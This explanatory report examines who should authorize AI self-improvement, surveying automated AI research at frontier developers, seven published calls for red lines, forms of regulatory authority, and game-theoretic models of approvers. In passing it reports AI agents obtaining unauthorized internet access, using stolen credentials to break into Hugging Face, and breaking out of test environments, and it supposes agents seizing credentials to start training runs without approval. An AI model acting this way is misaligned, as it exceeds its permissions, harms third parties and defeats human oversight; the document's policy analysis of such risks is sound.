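# Who may authorize AI self-improvement: developers, national regulators or international bodies

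## What is AI self-improvement, and what does it mean to authorize it?

AI self-improvement means AI systems doing a substantial part of the work of building better AI systems, whether by changing themselves or by designing their successors. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even more intelligent machines, and he called the likely result an "intelligence explosion". The subject was theoretical for decades, but it is now routine at the frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all use their own models to help build the next ones.

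Many people who want limits on AI self-improvement ask that no system improve itself without human approval, but most do not say whose. The approver could be the company's own management, a regulator in the country where the company works, or a body that answers to many states. Authorizing a step means giving permission that the step requires, so if the approver refuses, the work does not go ahead.

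### Automated research and the recursive loop

In practice, AI self-improvement today takes the form of automated AI research, in which AI systems carry out research and engineering on AI. A company runs copies of its own model as agents, meaning programs that pursue a task over many steps with little guidance. The agents write training code, find out why a training run crashed, or test an idea at small scale. The company then trains a new model using whatever worked, and gives the new model the same tasks.

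Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is a repeating cycle in which each improved AI system speeds up the making of the next. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, break the cycle into two steps. Better systems enlarge the effective research workforce because they do more of the work, do it faster and run as many copies at once. The larger workforce then produces better systems. Software improvements can speed up research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years because they depend on factories.

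The loop speeds up or dies down depending on how fast the research workforce grows compared with how fast new discoveries get harder to find. Researchers express this balance as r, the returns to research effort. If r is below 1, progress slows. At exactly 1 it keeps its pace, and above 1 it accelerates for as long as r stays there. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of r in three subfields of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. At those values, if research were fully automated and there were no other bottleneck, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

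The condition about bottlenecks matters a lot. Experiments need computing power, training runs can last three months or more, and some tasks may be hard to automate. The data behind the estimates of r are also thin. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) allow that growth could in principle become faster than exponential, but say that frictions in finite systems typically turn such growth into an S-curve, which levels off. The point at which growth in AI research would start to slow is unknown.

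Companies often use "RSI" more narrowly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it to mean a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet." Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks such systems could arrive in the near future, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). A legal ban on RSI in this narrow sense would forbid nothing that Anthropic says it does today, while a ban in the wider sense would arguably cover work already under way.

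### How much of the work AI already does

In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without considering their quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used standard economic models to estimate what the eightfold increase implies. He concluded that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though others at METR disagree.

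Coding is only part of research, so Anthropic added a broader measure in September. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of the research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and where its computing power goes. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The 26% figure made headlines, as in Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

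The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), described how Anthropic calculated the figure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 kinds of task. Claude investigated how the company does each kind, and a separate Claude model graded the result on a scale from no AI involvement to no human involvement. "Led" is the level just below the top, where AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the work measured reached full autonomy, though more than 90% was rated "collaboration" or higher. The exact level is somewhat doubtful because Claude models were assessing Claude's own involvement, but the direction is less so because the code figures and OpenAI's records show the same trend.

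OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, agents' total working time was less than humans'. The median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The company also reports that it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

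Hours of agent time measure only input, and the agents still need help. Over the preceding six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. So AI self-improvement and automated AI research are both established practice at these two companies, but people still largely choose the direction. In OpenAI's account, people also still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", which are the decisions an approval rule would govern.

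### Which decisions could need approval

The most frequent decision is to let a model do more research inside the company. Internal deployment, a company's use of its own model, usually begins before any public release, and outsiders may never hear of it. A company can gradually give its agents longer tasks, wider access to its systems or less supervision, so a rule would have to define how large an extension counts as a new step.

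The decision to start a training run that AI designed is easier to identify, because a large run has a start date and a budget. But if AI agents chose the data, wrote the code and selected the method, the people approving the run may understand the plan only through summaries that other agents prepared.

A developer may also use a much stronger model to build the next one. Safeguards that worked on the old model may fail on the stronger one, and Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system, one whose aims differ from those its makers intended, could "poison" the development of its successors. A rule for this case needs a capability threshold, a defined level of AI ability or of AI-driven progress at which extra safeguards or approvals apply. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a newly trained model predicts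 text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but points out that pretraining loss does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

An approval also has to cover the right scope of work. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, but about 85% of the lost computing power went to work on other models. A regulator who could block only that model would have slowed the company's research very little. An intelligence explosion would also bring a rapid series of such decisions, and an approver who needs months for each would have to approve whole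 ranges of work in advance or become the bottleneck.

### Measuring, deciding and checking

Discussions of oversight tend to conflate three jobs that different people can do. An evaluator measures how capable the model is, how fast research is going, and how well the safeguards work. An approver decides whether a self-improvement step may go ahead. A verifier checks, continuously or afterwards, whether the developer followed the rule or the terms of the permission.

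METR acted as an evaluator in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It studied internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the summary by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic did not need METR's permission for anything it did next. Unless some rule gives the evaluator a say, the developer also keeps the decision when it has an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access.

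Verification can exist without an approver. If two rival states agreed that nobody may train a model above a certain size, each would need a way to check the other's compliance, but neither would need anyone's consent for runs below the limit. An approver without a verifier has to rely on the applicant's honesty. That is a weak safeguard for AI because training runs, as Anthropic observes, are far easier to hide than missile silos.

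One institution may do all three jobs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews a reactor's safety, licenses the reactor and keeps resident inspectors at the plant. An approver can also accept another authority's findings instead of doing the work itself, which is called reliance.

### The forms authority can take

Under a consent power, nobody may take the step until the approver says yes. For example, no company may sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it.

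Under an objection power, the step may go ahead unless the authority stops it, often within a set time. The FDA has this power too, at an earlier stage. A company applies to test an experimental drug on people and may begin after thirty days unless the agency orders a hold. The two powers differ most when the authority does nothing. If an understaffed agency falls behind, the work stops under a consent power but goes ahead under an objection power. In automated AI research, the developer will usually know far more than the authority and move far faster, so what happens by default could decide more cases than how well anyone judges them.

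Certification is narrower. A qualified body attests that a product or process meets a published standard, which allows it to go ahead. In the European Union, private firms called notified bodies certify higher-risk medical devices before manufacturers may sell them. The certifier checks only whether the device meets the standard, so certification depends on having a good one. Nobody has written such a standard for full RSI. OpenAI concedes that it does not yet know how to get there safely, so a certifier would have little to assess safety against.

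Notice with consultation is the weakest form. Under the 1991 Espoo Convention, a state planning a project likely to cause significant environmental harm across a border must notify and consult the affected states, but it keeps the final decision. This is not strictly authorization, since the project can proceed even if every affected state objects. It still provides a way to consult third-party states, which neither host a frontier developer nor race against one but would share in the harm if something went wrong.

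### Who might hold it

The developer could authorize self-improvement through internal approval by its own officers, committees, board or trust. These people know the systems best and can act within hours, but they also stand to gain from saying yes. A national regulator would be more independent of the company and could legally enforce a refusal, though only within its own jurisdiction.

The risk does not stay inside one country. Agents that OpenAI was testing in 2026 obtained unauthorized internet access and broke into another company, Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues fear that more capable systems could persist on networks beyond their operators' reach. They also warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, which would give its rivals a motive to strike first. These risks are the case for the third candidate, an international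 body whose authorization would be valid in every participating state.

A fourth answer is that nobody may approve the step yet. Its supporters can point to OpenAI's admission and to Fortune (2026), which reports that many AI safety experts fear that work on keeping AI systems true to human intentions will fall behind the growth in the systems' abilities. But someone would still have to decide when approval may be given. Anthropic says of pauses in general that a credible one must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

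## Whose approval do the published calls for limits require?

Between March 2024 and September 2026, scientists, AI company employees, campaigners, national leaders and the UN's human rights chief issued seven prominent calls relevant to AI self-improvement. None specifies who may approve it. Two would require human approval but don't identify which human, three would hold the work back until it is safe but don't establish who decides that it is, and the other two wouldn't forbid anything.

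### The seven calls and their signatories

The earliest call, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), came out of a meeting in Beijing on March 10 and 11, 2024, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) series. A red line is a limit that no AI system may cross. The Safe AI Forum, a project of the research non-profit FAR.AI, held the meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The participants included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. On the second day, the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic by FAR.AI's account.

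The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed on September 22, 2025, as the UN General Assembly gathered in New York. Two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run it. More than 200 prominent people had signed at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). The campaign now lists more than 300 prominent signatories and over 90 organizations. Some signatories work at companies that a red line would bind, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organization.

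A month later the Future of Life Institute, a US-based think tank, issued a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially exceeds human cognitive performance in essentially every domain. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Statement on Superintelligence*. Daily Sabah reported that Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, called the companies' race "wildly out of step" with what the public wants and what scientists think is safe.

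Employees of the developers wrote the next call for limits, "Pacing the Frontier", which appeared on July 28, 2026. It had more than 1,200 signatures by the following afternoon (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan.

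Three more calls came within eleven days in September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments. In a speech on September 7, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had already asked the states that host AI development to agree on red lines, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). He went further in an open letter on September 14, calling company self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

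On September 21, 2026, the President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* with 22 signatories from 20 states and the European Commission. A few of the signatories are foreign ministers, though people usually describe the group as heads of state and government. The first list included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not Britain, France, or the United States and China, where the leading developers are.

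The civil society groups CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect responded on September 24 with their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). By their count, more than 27 leaders then supported the intergovernmental call. Twenty-two organizations and nine individuals had signed the groups' own statement by September 28.

| Call | What it would forbid or limit | Who may lift the limit | Who checks |
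|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, March 2024 | AI able to copy or improve itself, or to create systems as capable as itself, without human approval and assistance | A human; no office or body named | Developers must prove compliance; states register large models; an international audit reviews national rules |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | No particular red line; one example covers self-improvement without human authorization | In the example, a human; no office or body named | Suggested: national regulators and an international verification body |
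| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 (You On AI Field Guide) | Development of superintelligence | Nobody named; requires scientific consensus and public buy-in | Nobody named |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 (Nolan) | Nothing yet | Does not arise | An international effort would first build the tools |
| Türk's letter, September 2026 (Global Issues) | Use of RSI, until research makes it safe | Nobody named | States that host developers |
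| Leaders' call, September 2026 (President of the Republic of Finland) | Nothing; asks for mandatory testing before deployment | Does not arise | Independent evaluators, and perhaps an international institution |
| Statement on RSI, September 2026 (CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect) | RSI, until it can proceed safely | Not stated; an independent authority would judge the developer's evidence | Independent auditors, and an authority able to verify thresholds |

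### What the wording leaves open

The scientists in Beijing wanted no AI system to "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". They extended this to the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability, so the red line covers designing a successor as well as self-modification. The words "be able to" limit what a system can do, so agents that could start a training run on their own would cross the red line even if they always asked first. "Assistance" means that a person must also contribute something to the work, though any person would satisfy the requirement.

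The same document also proposes that states register models and training runs above certain thresholds, which would give them "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". An international audit would judge whether each state's rules met a global standard, and a country that failed could lose access to global markets. The scheme does not connect registration or audits to the approval clause, though. By registering, a developer would tell its government about a large run but would not need its consent, and the auditors would examine the state's rules rather than the run. Six months later, another letter from scientists made a similar proposal, as Fortune (2024) reported. It called for national AI authorities and eventually an international body to ensure that states adopted "model registration, disclosure, and tripwires".

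The *Global Call*, as signed, asks for an international agreement on red lines and does not mention self-improvement. The phrase "explicit human authorization" comes from the campaign's list of frequently asked questions, which gives the example of a ban on building or deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The campaigners credit that idea to Chinese and American scientists. They also state that they do not focus on endorsing any specific red line, and that their answers may not reflect every signatory's views. So it would be a mistake to cite the 300 signatories, including Pachocki, as supporters of a rule on human authorization.

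The example is also ambiguous. It could ban any system capable of improving itself without permission, in which case no approval could make such a system lawful. Or it could allow people to build the system as long as someone authorizes the improvement. The campaign comes closer to naming an approver in its answer on enforcement, which has national governments create bodies to "license advanced AI systems". Licensing would give those bodies the power to consent, but the answer does not specify whether a developer would need a licence before using a new model for its own research.

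Leaving the approver unnamed may make agreement easier. The campaigners call red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", and two rivals that would never accept each other's regulators might still agree that a machine should not redesign itself unsupervised. Negotiators could settle the rest later, as some full treaty drafts try to do. Until then, if a rule requires "a human" without specifying who, that human will be one of the developer's employees, because only the developer controls the computers and the agents.

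*AI red lines*, by members of a World Economic Forum council, gives "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of behaviour to prohibit, but it also doesn't say who could authorize it. It says a good red line should be clear, forbid something obviously unacceptable, and apply consistently across places and times. A red line that any developer could lift by its own approval would be hard to apply consistently, because the same training run would be permitted in one company and forbidden in another, depending on how cautious the managers were.

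Türk came nearest to ruling out particular approvers. He wrote that no company may "decide by itself which risks the world must accept", and that no country can govern the technology alone. These statements count against making either the developer or a single national regulator the sole approver, but he did not propose an international body to give consent. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, writes for the Future of Life Institute that Türk urged countries to press companies to limit RSI until the research to make it safe is complete. According to the *Statement on RSI*, he asked the companies directly. In both accounts, the limit depends on pressure, and someone would still have to judge when the research was complete.

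The superintelligence statement also names no institution to decide when its conditions are met. Scientific consensus and public support are reasonable conditions, but the statement doesn't specify whether a survey of researchers would be enough to show consensus, or whether the public must be in favor in one country or in all of them. If a developer announced that both conditions were met, opponents could dispute it, but no one would have the authority to decide who was right.

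The leaders' call and the *Statement on RSI* came out three days apart and differ most over work inside the companies. The leaders want mandatory testing before deployment, but a company could take "deployment" to mean public release. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". States would then meet only after the developer already had the model. The civil society groups object that "the companies set, measure, and judge their own limits". They want governments to establish a common threshold with independent verification, and an authority to which developers must demonstrate safety, "including for internal deployment". Of the seven calls, this comes closest to requiring an outside approver, but the groups do not say whether the authority would be national or international,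 or whether work must stop while it considers the evidence.

### An engineer clicks "approve"

Suppose AI agents at a frontier developer have chosen the data for a successor model, written the training code and tested the method at small scale. They submit a short summary and ask for permission to begin the full run. An engineer reads the summary and clicks "approve", and the run starts.

The engineer's click counts as explicit human approval under the Beijing wording. Whether there was human "assistance" is more doubtful, since the agents did everything else, although the company could argue that people built the tools and supplied the computing power. The button must also be secure. If the agents could get the credentials to start the run themselves, the system would be able to improve itself without approval, whatever the engineer did. This is a realistic worry, because the OpenAI models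 that broke into Hugging Face used stolen credentials, as Nolan reported. If the button is secure and people gave some help, the click is enough to satisfy the wording. A very large run would also need to be registered, but registration only requires giving notice.

The click also satisfies the *Global Call*'s example, at least if the example is read as allowing people to build such systems. It does not violate "Pacing the Frontier", which says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the US government to support an international effort to build them. If testing takes place before deployment, the click is also compatible with the leaders' call, which requires AI to remain under human direction, oversight and control.

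A run approved only by employees would fail under the other three calls. The Future of Life Institute's prohibition would bar a run meant to produce superintelligence, regardless of which employees consented, but would not cover a run with a lesser aim. Türk's letter and the *Statement on RSI* would both hold the run back if it counted as RSI. The run would also lack the independent check that the civil society groups want.

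An engineer alone can satisfy the two calls that make human approval the test. The three calls that an engineer cannot satisfy do not specify whose approval would be enough. By the companies' own accounts, people still decide whether to scale up or deploy a system, so a rule with the popular wording "human approval" would probably permit most of what the companies do now. International lawyers might read the phrase more strictly, but its plain meaning does not exclude approval by the company itself.

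Some public figures reject the developer's judgment without proposing anyone else's. The signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, who include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, endorsed it in light of Anthropic's public offering. The statement accuses the company of warning about RSI while it "races to build it first". It argues against trusting one company's approval but contains no rule on self-improvement that a regulator could apply.

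### The case that nobody may approve yet

Others think it is premature to look for an approver. Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Andrea Miotti writes for ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* contains a broader demand for a worldwide halt to frontier AI.

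The position seems to rest on the idea that whoever approves a step must be able to tell whether it is safe. If OpenAI does not know how to reach full RSI safely, a regulator or a UN body is unlikely to know either, because it would depend on much the same science. Moving the decision to a more impartial institution would remove the commercial motive for a wrong answer but would not supply the missing knowledge. A mistaken approval would also be worse than a mistaken refusal, because it could produce a system that people cannot bring back under control, whereas a refusal would delay the benefits of better AI. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, told Nolan that it would be "insane" to hand over the controls to a self-improving system that was not clearly aligned.

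The campaigners also doubt that companies will keep the means to judge whether their models are dangerous. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026) cites an August 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models had reached dangerous levels. The report came about a week after the company warned of critical cyber capabilities. Other staff may have taken over the team's work, but the report suggests that management can easily reorganize an internal approver.

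Bills in the United States and Britain would ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). More than 70 British MPs and peers urged Andy Burnham to support Alex Sobel's bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

A ban on superintelligence is a weaker limit on self-improvement than it looks, because a company can automate much of its research while denying that it is trying to build superintelligence. Someone would have to decide when an ordinary run had become a forbidden one, so the question of who decides would remain. A moratorium on all frontier AI avoids that difficulty, but it would also stop work that has little to do with self-improvement, and it would hold only where governments enforced it. It also has little support among the employees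 who signed "Pacing the Frontier". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They want the option of one, with a third party able to verify that everybody has slowed down.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is the fullest study of how researchers in the field see such limits. It reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers, four had formerly worked at them, nine were academics and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Twenty named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they split over whether red lines were a good idea, and even the supporters saw problems.

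One worry about red lines is that a line precise enough to enforce may miss the danger. A regulator can measure a benchmark score, but the score is a poor indicator of a runaway self-improvement loop. A forecasting researcher told the interviewers that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk that worries people. A researcher at a frontier developer expected verification to be "a nightmare". Some participants thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.

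They also disagreed about how early to set a threshold, since one set too early could block useful work and one set too late would not help. One frontier researcher expected AI to reach whatever threshold people chose, and expected this to be "not that big of a deal". Later events partly support this view. If governments had set the threshold in 2025 at the point where AI writes most of a developer's code, Anthropic would have crossed it by May 2026 with people still directing the research. But Anthropic's progress also accelerated markedly over that period, so the threshold would not have been meaningless.

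The study is a limited guide to opinion because the 182 people invited were not a random sample and one author alone developed the categories for the answers. The interviewers also defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response if crossed, which is looser than a prohibition that an approver can lift. The doubts are therefore more about where to put the threshold than about who should hold the power.

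Still, because a line is hard to specify, the choice of approver is harder to avoid. A former frontier researcher described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Someone applying a fixed number needs no wisdom and has little room to bend it. If a number cannot capture the risk, someone has to judge each case, and it matters a great deal whether that person works for the developer, its government or neither.

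Five participants clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Seventeen of the 25 predicted that companies would increasingly keep their best research systems for internal use, out of public view, and transparency would help with that problem. But reports would not give outsiders a veto, so approval would still rest with the company. One professor doubted that even the company's own staff would keep that power for long. He expected people to become the bottleneck once AI can run whole research cycles, and said "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

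## Why does the outcome depend on who decides?

A developer, a national regulator and an international body could agree on every fact about a training run and still decide differently, because they may care about different people's losses or have authority over different developers. The result also depends on how many approvers there are, and whether one can give permission alone or all must agree. Small models with invented numbers can illustrate these effects, but they can't establish how dangerous any real run is.

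### One developer's gain and everybody's risk

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the game theorist Vincent Conitzer imagines two players, which could be companies or countries, each deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who goes ahead gains a benefit of 1, while the other gains nothing from that decision. Going ahead also exposes both players to an expected harm of r, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. For example, r = 3/4 could mean a 1% chance of a loss 75 times as large as the benefit. If both players go ahead, each faces an expected harm of 2r.

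At r = 3/4, a player who goes ahead alone gains 1/4 while the other loses 3/4. If both go ahead, each loses 1/2, and if neither does, each gets 0. Going ahead always adds 1/4 to a player's own result, so it is the better choice whatever the other player does. Yet both players would do better if neither went ahead than if both did. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. At r = 1/4, both players go ahead and are better off for it. At r = 3/2, going ahead harms the player who does it more than it helps, so neither has a reason to do it.

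The players in Conitzer's game act without permission, but a small extension adds an approver. An approver who considers only the developer's interests compares 1 with r, and approves the step when r is below 1. An approver who gives both players equal weight compares 1 with 2r, and approves only when r is below 1/2. The two can therefore disagree even when both are right about the risk. At r = 3/4, the developer's management would approve the step because the developer gains 1/4, while the impartial approver would refuse because the two players together lose 1/2.

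If there are N exposed parties, including the developer, the total harm is Nr and the impartial approver agrees only when r is below 1/N. With ten parties the limit is 1/10, and with the 193 member states of the United Nations it is about 0.005. The limit falls as N grows because each party suffers the harm in full, as in a pandemic. If the parties split a fixed loss instead, r would shrink as N grew and the decision would stay the same. The 1/N rule therefore fits a runaway AI system much better than a fire at a data center.

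Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds a similar gap in a model of two players racing to build artificial general intelligence. Suppose deployment costs 10 and has a 90% chance of being safe, and a failure causes each player a loss of 100. By Tan's formulas, a leader who counts only its own losses should deploy once the prize is worth more than about 22, while a planner who counts both players' losses should wait until it is worth more than about 33. Even a developer that fully accounts for its own losses would therefore deploy too early by the planner's standard.

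The argument for a wider approver is weaker if r is above 1. Conitzer reports that most people at an AI safety event he attended in October 2026 would put r much higher than 3/2. If they are right, a developer that understood the danger would refuse out of self-interest, at least in this version of the game. They would then disagree with developers mainly about the size of r, and an outside approver would help only by estimating r better.

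An approver that represents more parties can also be less cautious. Conitzer sets the benefit to the other player at zero and mentions that it could be positive or negative without affecting his argument, but it does affect an approver's decision. If each other party receives a benefit b, the total becomes 1 + (N − 1)b − Nr. With ten parties, r = 1.2 and b = 1.3, as might happen if a system mostly helped patients who never paid its developer, the developer alone would lose 0.2 and refuse. The ten together would gain 1 + 11.7 − 12, or 0.7, so an international body would agree. Its consent would only permit the work, so somebody would still have to pay the developer to proceed.

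Each additional party adds b − r to the total, so counting more parties favors approval when the others expect to gain more than they risk, and refusal when they don't. At r = 3/4 and b = 0, ten parties together lose 6.5. If b is 0.8 instead, they gain 0.7, and the international body agrees with the developer. For a rival that expects to lose military or commercial standing, b may well be negative, and counting that rival makes refusal more likely.

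### When a rival may go ahead anyway

Conitzer also considers the opposite assumption about risk, that a second self-improvement process adds no danger to the first. This would be true if such processes either always ended in disaster or never did, and nobody knew which. At r = 3/2, a player who goes ahead while the other holds back drops from 0 to −1/2, so both holding back is stable. But if the other player goes ahead, a player who holds back gets −3/2 instead of −1/2. Both going ahead is therefore stable too, although it leaves both players worse off than if both held back.

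Conitzer compares this to two tenants in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and one candle is enough to burn down the whole house. Neither would light one if they lived there alone, but if the neighbor is going to light candles anyway, a tenant might as well enjoy some too. He thinks people could end up in this position by habit, if they had always lit small candles safely and then stores began selling only large ones. AI companies are similarly used to everyone pushing ahead.

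A regulator that cares equally about everyone but has authority over only one developer should decide differently depending on whether risks add up. If risks add up and r is 3/4, it should refuse whatever the rival does, because another run always leaves the two players worse off by 1/2 in total. If risks don't add up and the rival has already started, a second run brings a benefit of 1 and no further harm, so even an impartial regulator would approve it. The regulator would need authority over both developers to prevent the bad outcome. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably in between. At r = 3/2, the impartial regulator would approve the second run only if it added less than a third as much risk as the first.

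In Tan's race, the shared loss drops out of the decision in the same way, because a player who waits will still suffer it if the rival fails. With the earlier numbers, each player deploys once the prize is worth about 11, half the threshold that its own exposure to ruin would justify. An approver has more reason to hurry the more it worries that its rival is careless. If it gives its own system a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 85%, the threshold falls below 6.

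Tan assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will keep accelerating. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which treats a pause as a real choice for both sides. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If two states think losing control would be bad enough compared with the prize, pausing is in each state's own interest. If they think it would be somewhat less bad, mutual racing and mutual pausing can both be stable, and the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to hold back.

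Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, get a comparable result for two profit-seeking firms whose risk grows as their technology gets further ahead of safety research. At low risk, the firms race. At high risk, all-out racing is no longer stable, but the firms can keep to the pace of safety research. At intermediate risk, either pattern can last. In one intermediate case, a leader that slows down until a racing rival catches up earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing. Two equally advanced firms that both kept to the safe pace would earn 0.40 each. In such a case, an approver that both firms trusted could move them to this better outcome. At low risk, the approver would have to enforce its refusals, because each firm would gain by breaking an agreement to keep to the safe pace.

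### When any one approver can say yes

Approvers with the same unselfish aims can still make bad decisions as a group, because each sometimes misjudges a project. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several agents who can each act alone and who want to act only if it would benefit everyone. If a project is bad and each agent independently has a probability p of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one of N agents goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

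Suppose any one of five national regulators can authorize a run whose risks are worldwide, and each independently approves 10% of bad projects by mistake. The chance that all five refuse a given bad project is 0.9^5, or 59%, so it passes 41% of the time. This happens because the most optimistic regulator decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting, which many other people could have done but hadn't.

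National law does not necessarily solve the problem. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if people defer to their own country's law on an international matter, the country with the most favorable view of the project is the most likely to allow it. The agents can do better by being more cautious when they know that others could also act. In one version of the model with four agents, each should act only if its estimate of the benefit exceeds zero by at least one standard deviation of the usual error. The agents can also vote. If three of the five regulators had to agree, a bad project would pass less than 1% of the time.

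### When every approver must agree

Unanimity reverses the problem, because the most pessimistic approver now decides. If ten states must all consent and each independently has a 90% chance of backing a good project, the project has only a 35% chance (0.9^10) of passing. For five approvers who are each right 90% of the time, the results under different rules are as follows.

| Approvals needed out of five | Bad projects that pass | Good projects that pass |
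|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 99.999% |
| Three | 0.9% | 99% |
| Four | 0.05% | 92% |
| Five | 0.001% | 59% |

The best rule depends on how harmful it is to approve a bad proposal compared with rejecting a good one. Sah and Stiglitz show in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) that requiring a second approval is worthwhile if it is better to reject a project when two reviewers disagree. Suppose half of all proposals are good and bring a gain of 1, while the rest are bad and bring a loss of 10. A single approver who is right 90% of the time produces an average loss of 0.05 per proposal. If there are two such approvers and either can approve a proposal alone, the average loss rises to about 0.46. If both must agree, the average becomes a gain of about 0.36, even though they reject 19% of the good proposals.

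Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, proposes a voting rule between the extremes for states that want different things. The paper concerns geoengineering, which one country could carry out cheaply and impose on the rest. Under its model, if too much geoengineering is three times as harmful as too little, any increase should need the support of three-quarters of the voters, while a quarter could force a reduction. If the loss were ten times as bad as the forgone benefit, the same formula would require 91% support for an increase. The formula assumes that all voters weigh the two errors alike, but rival states may not.

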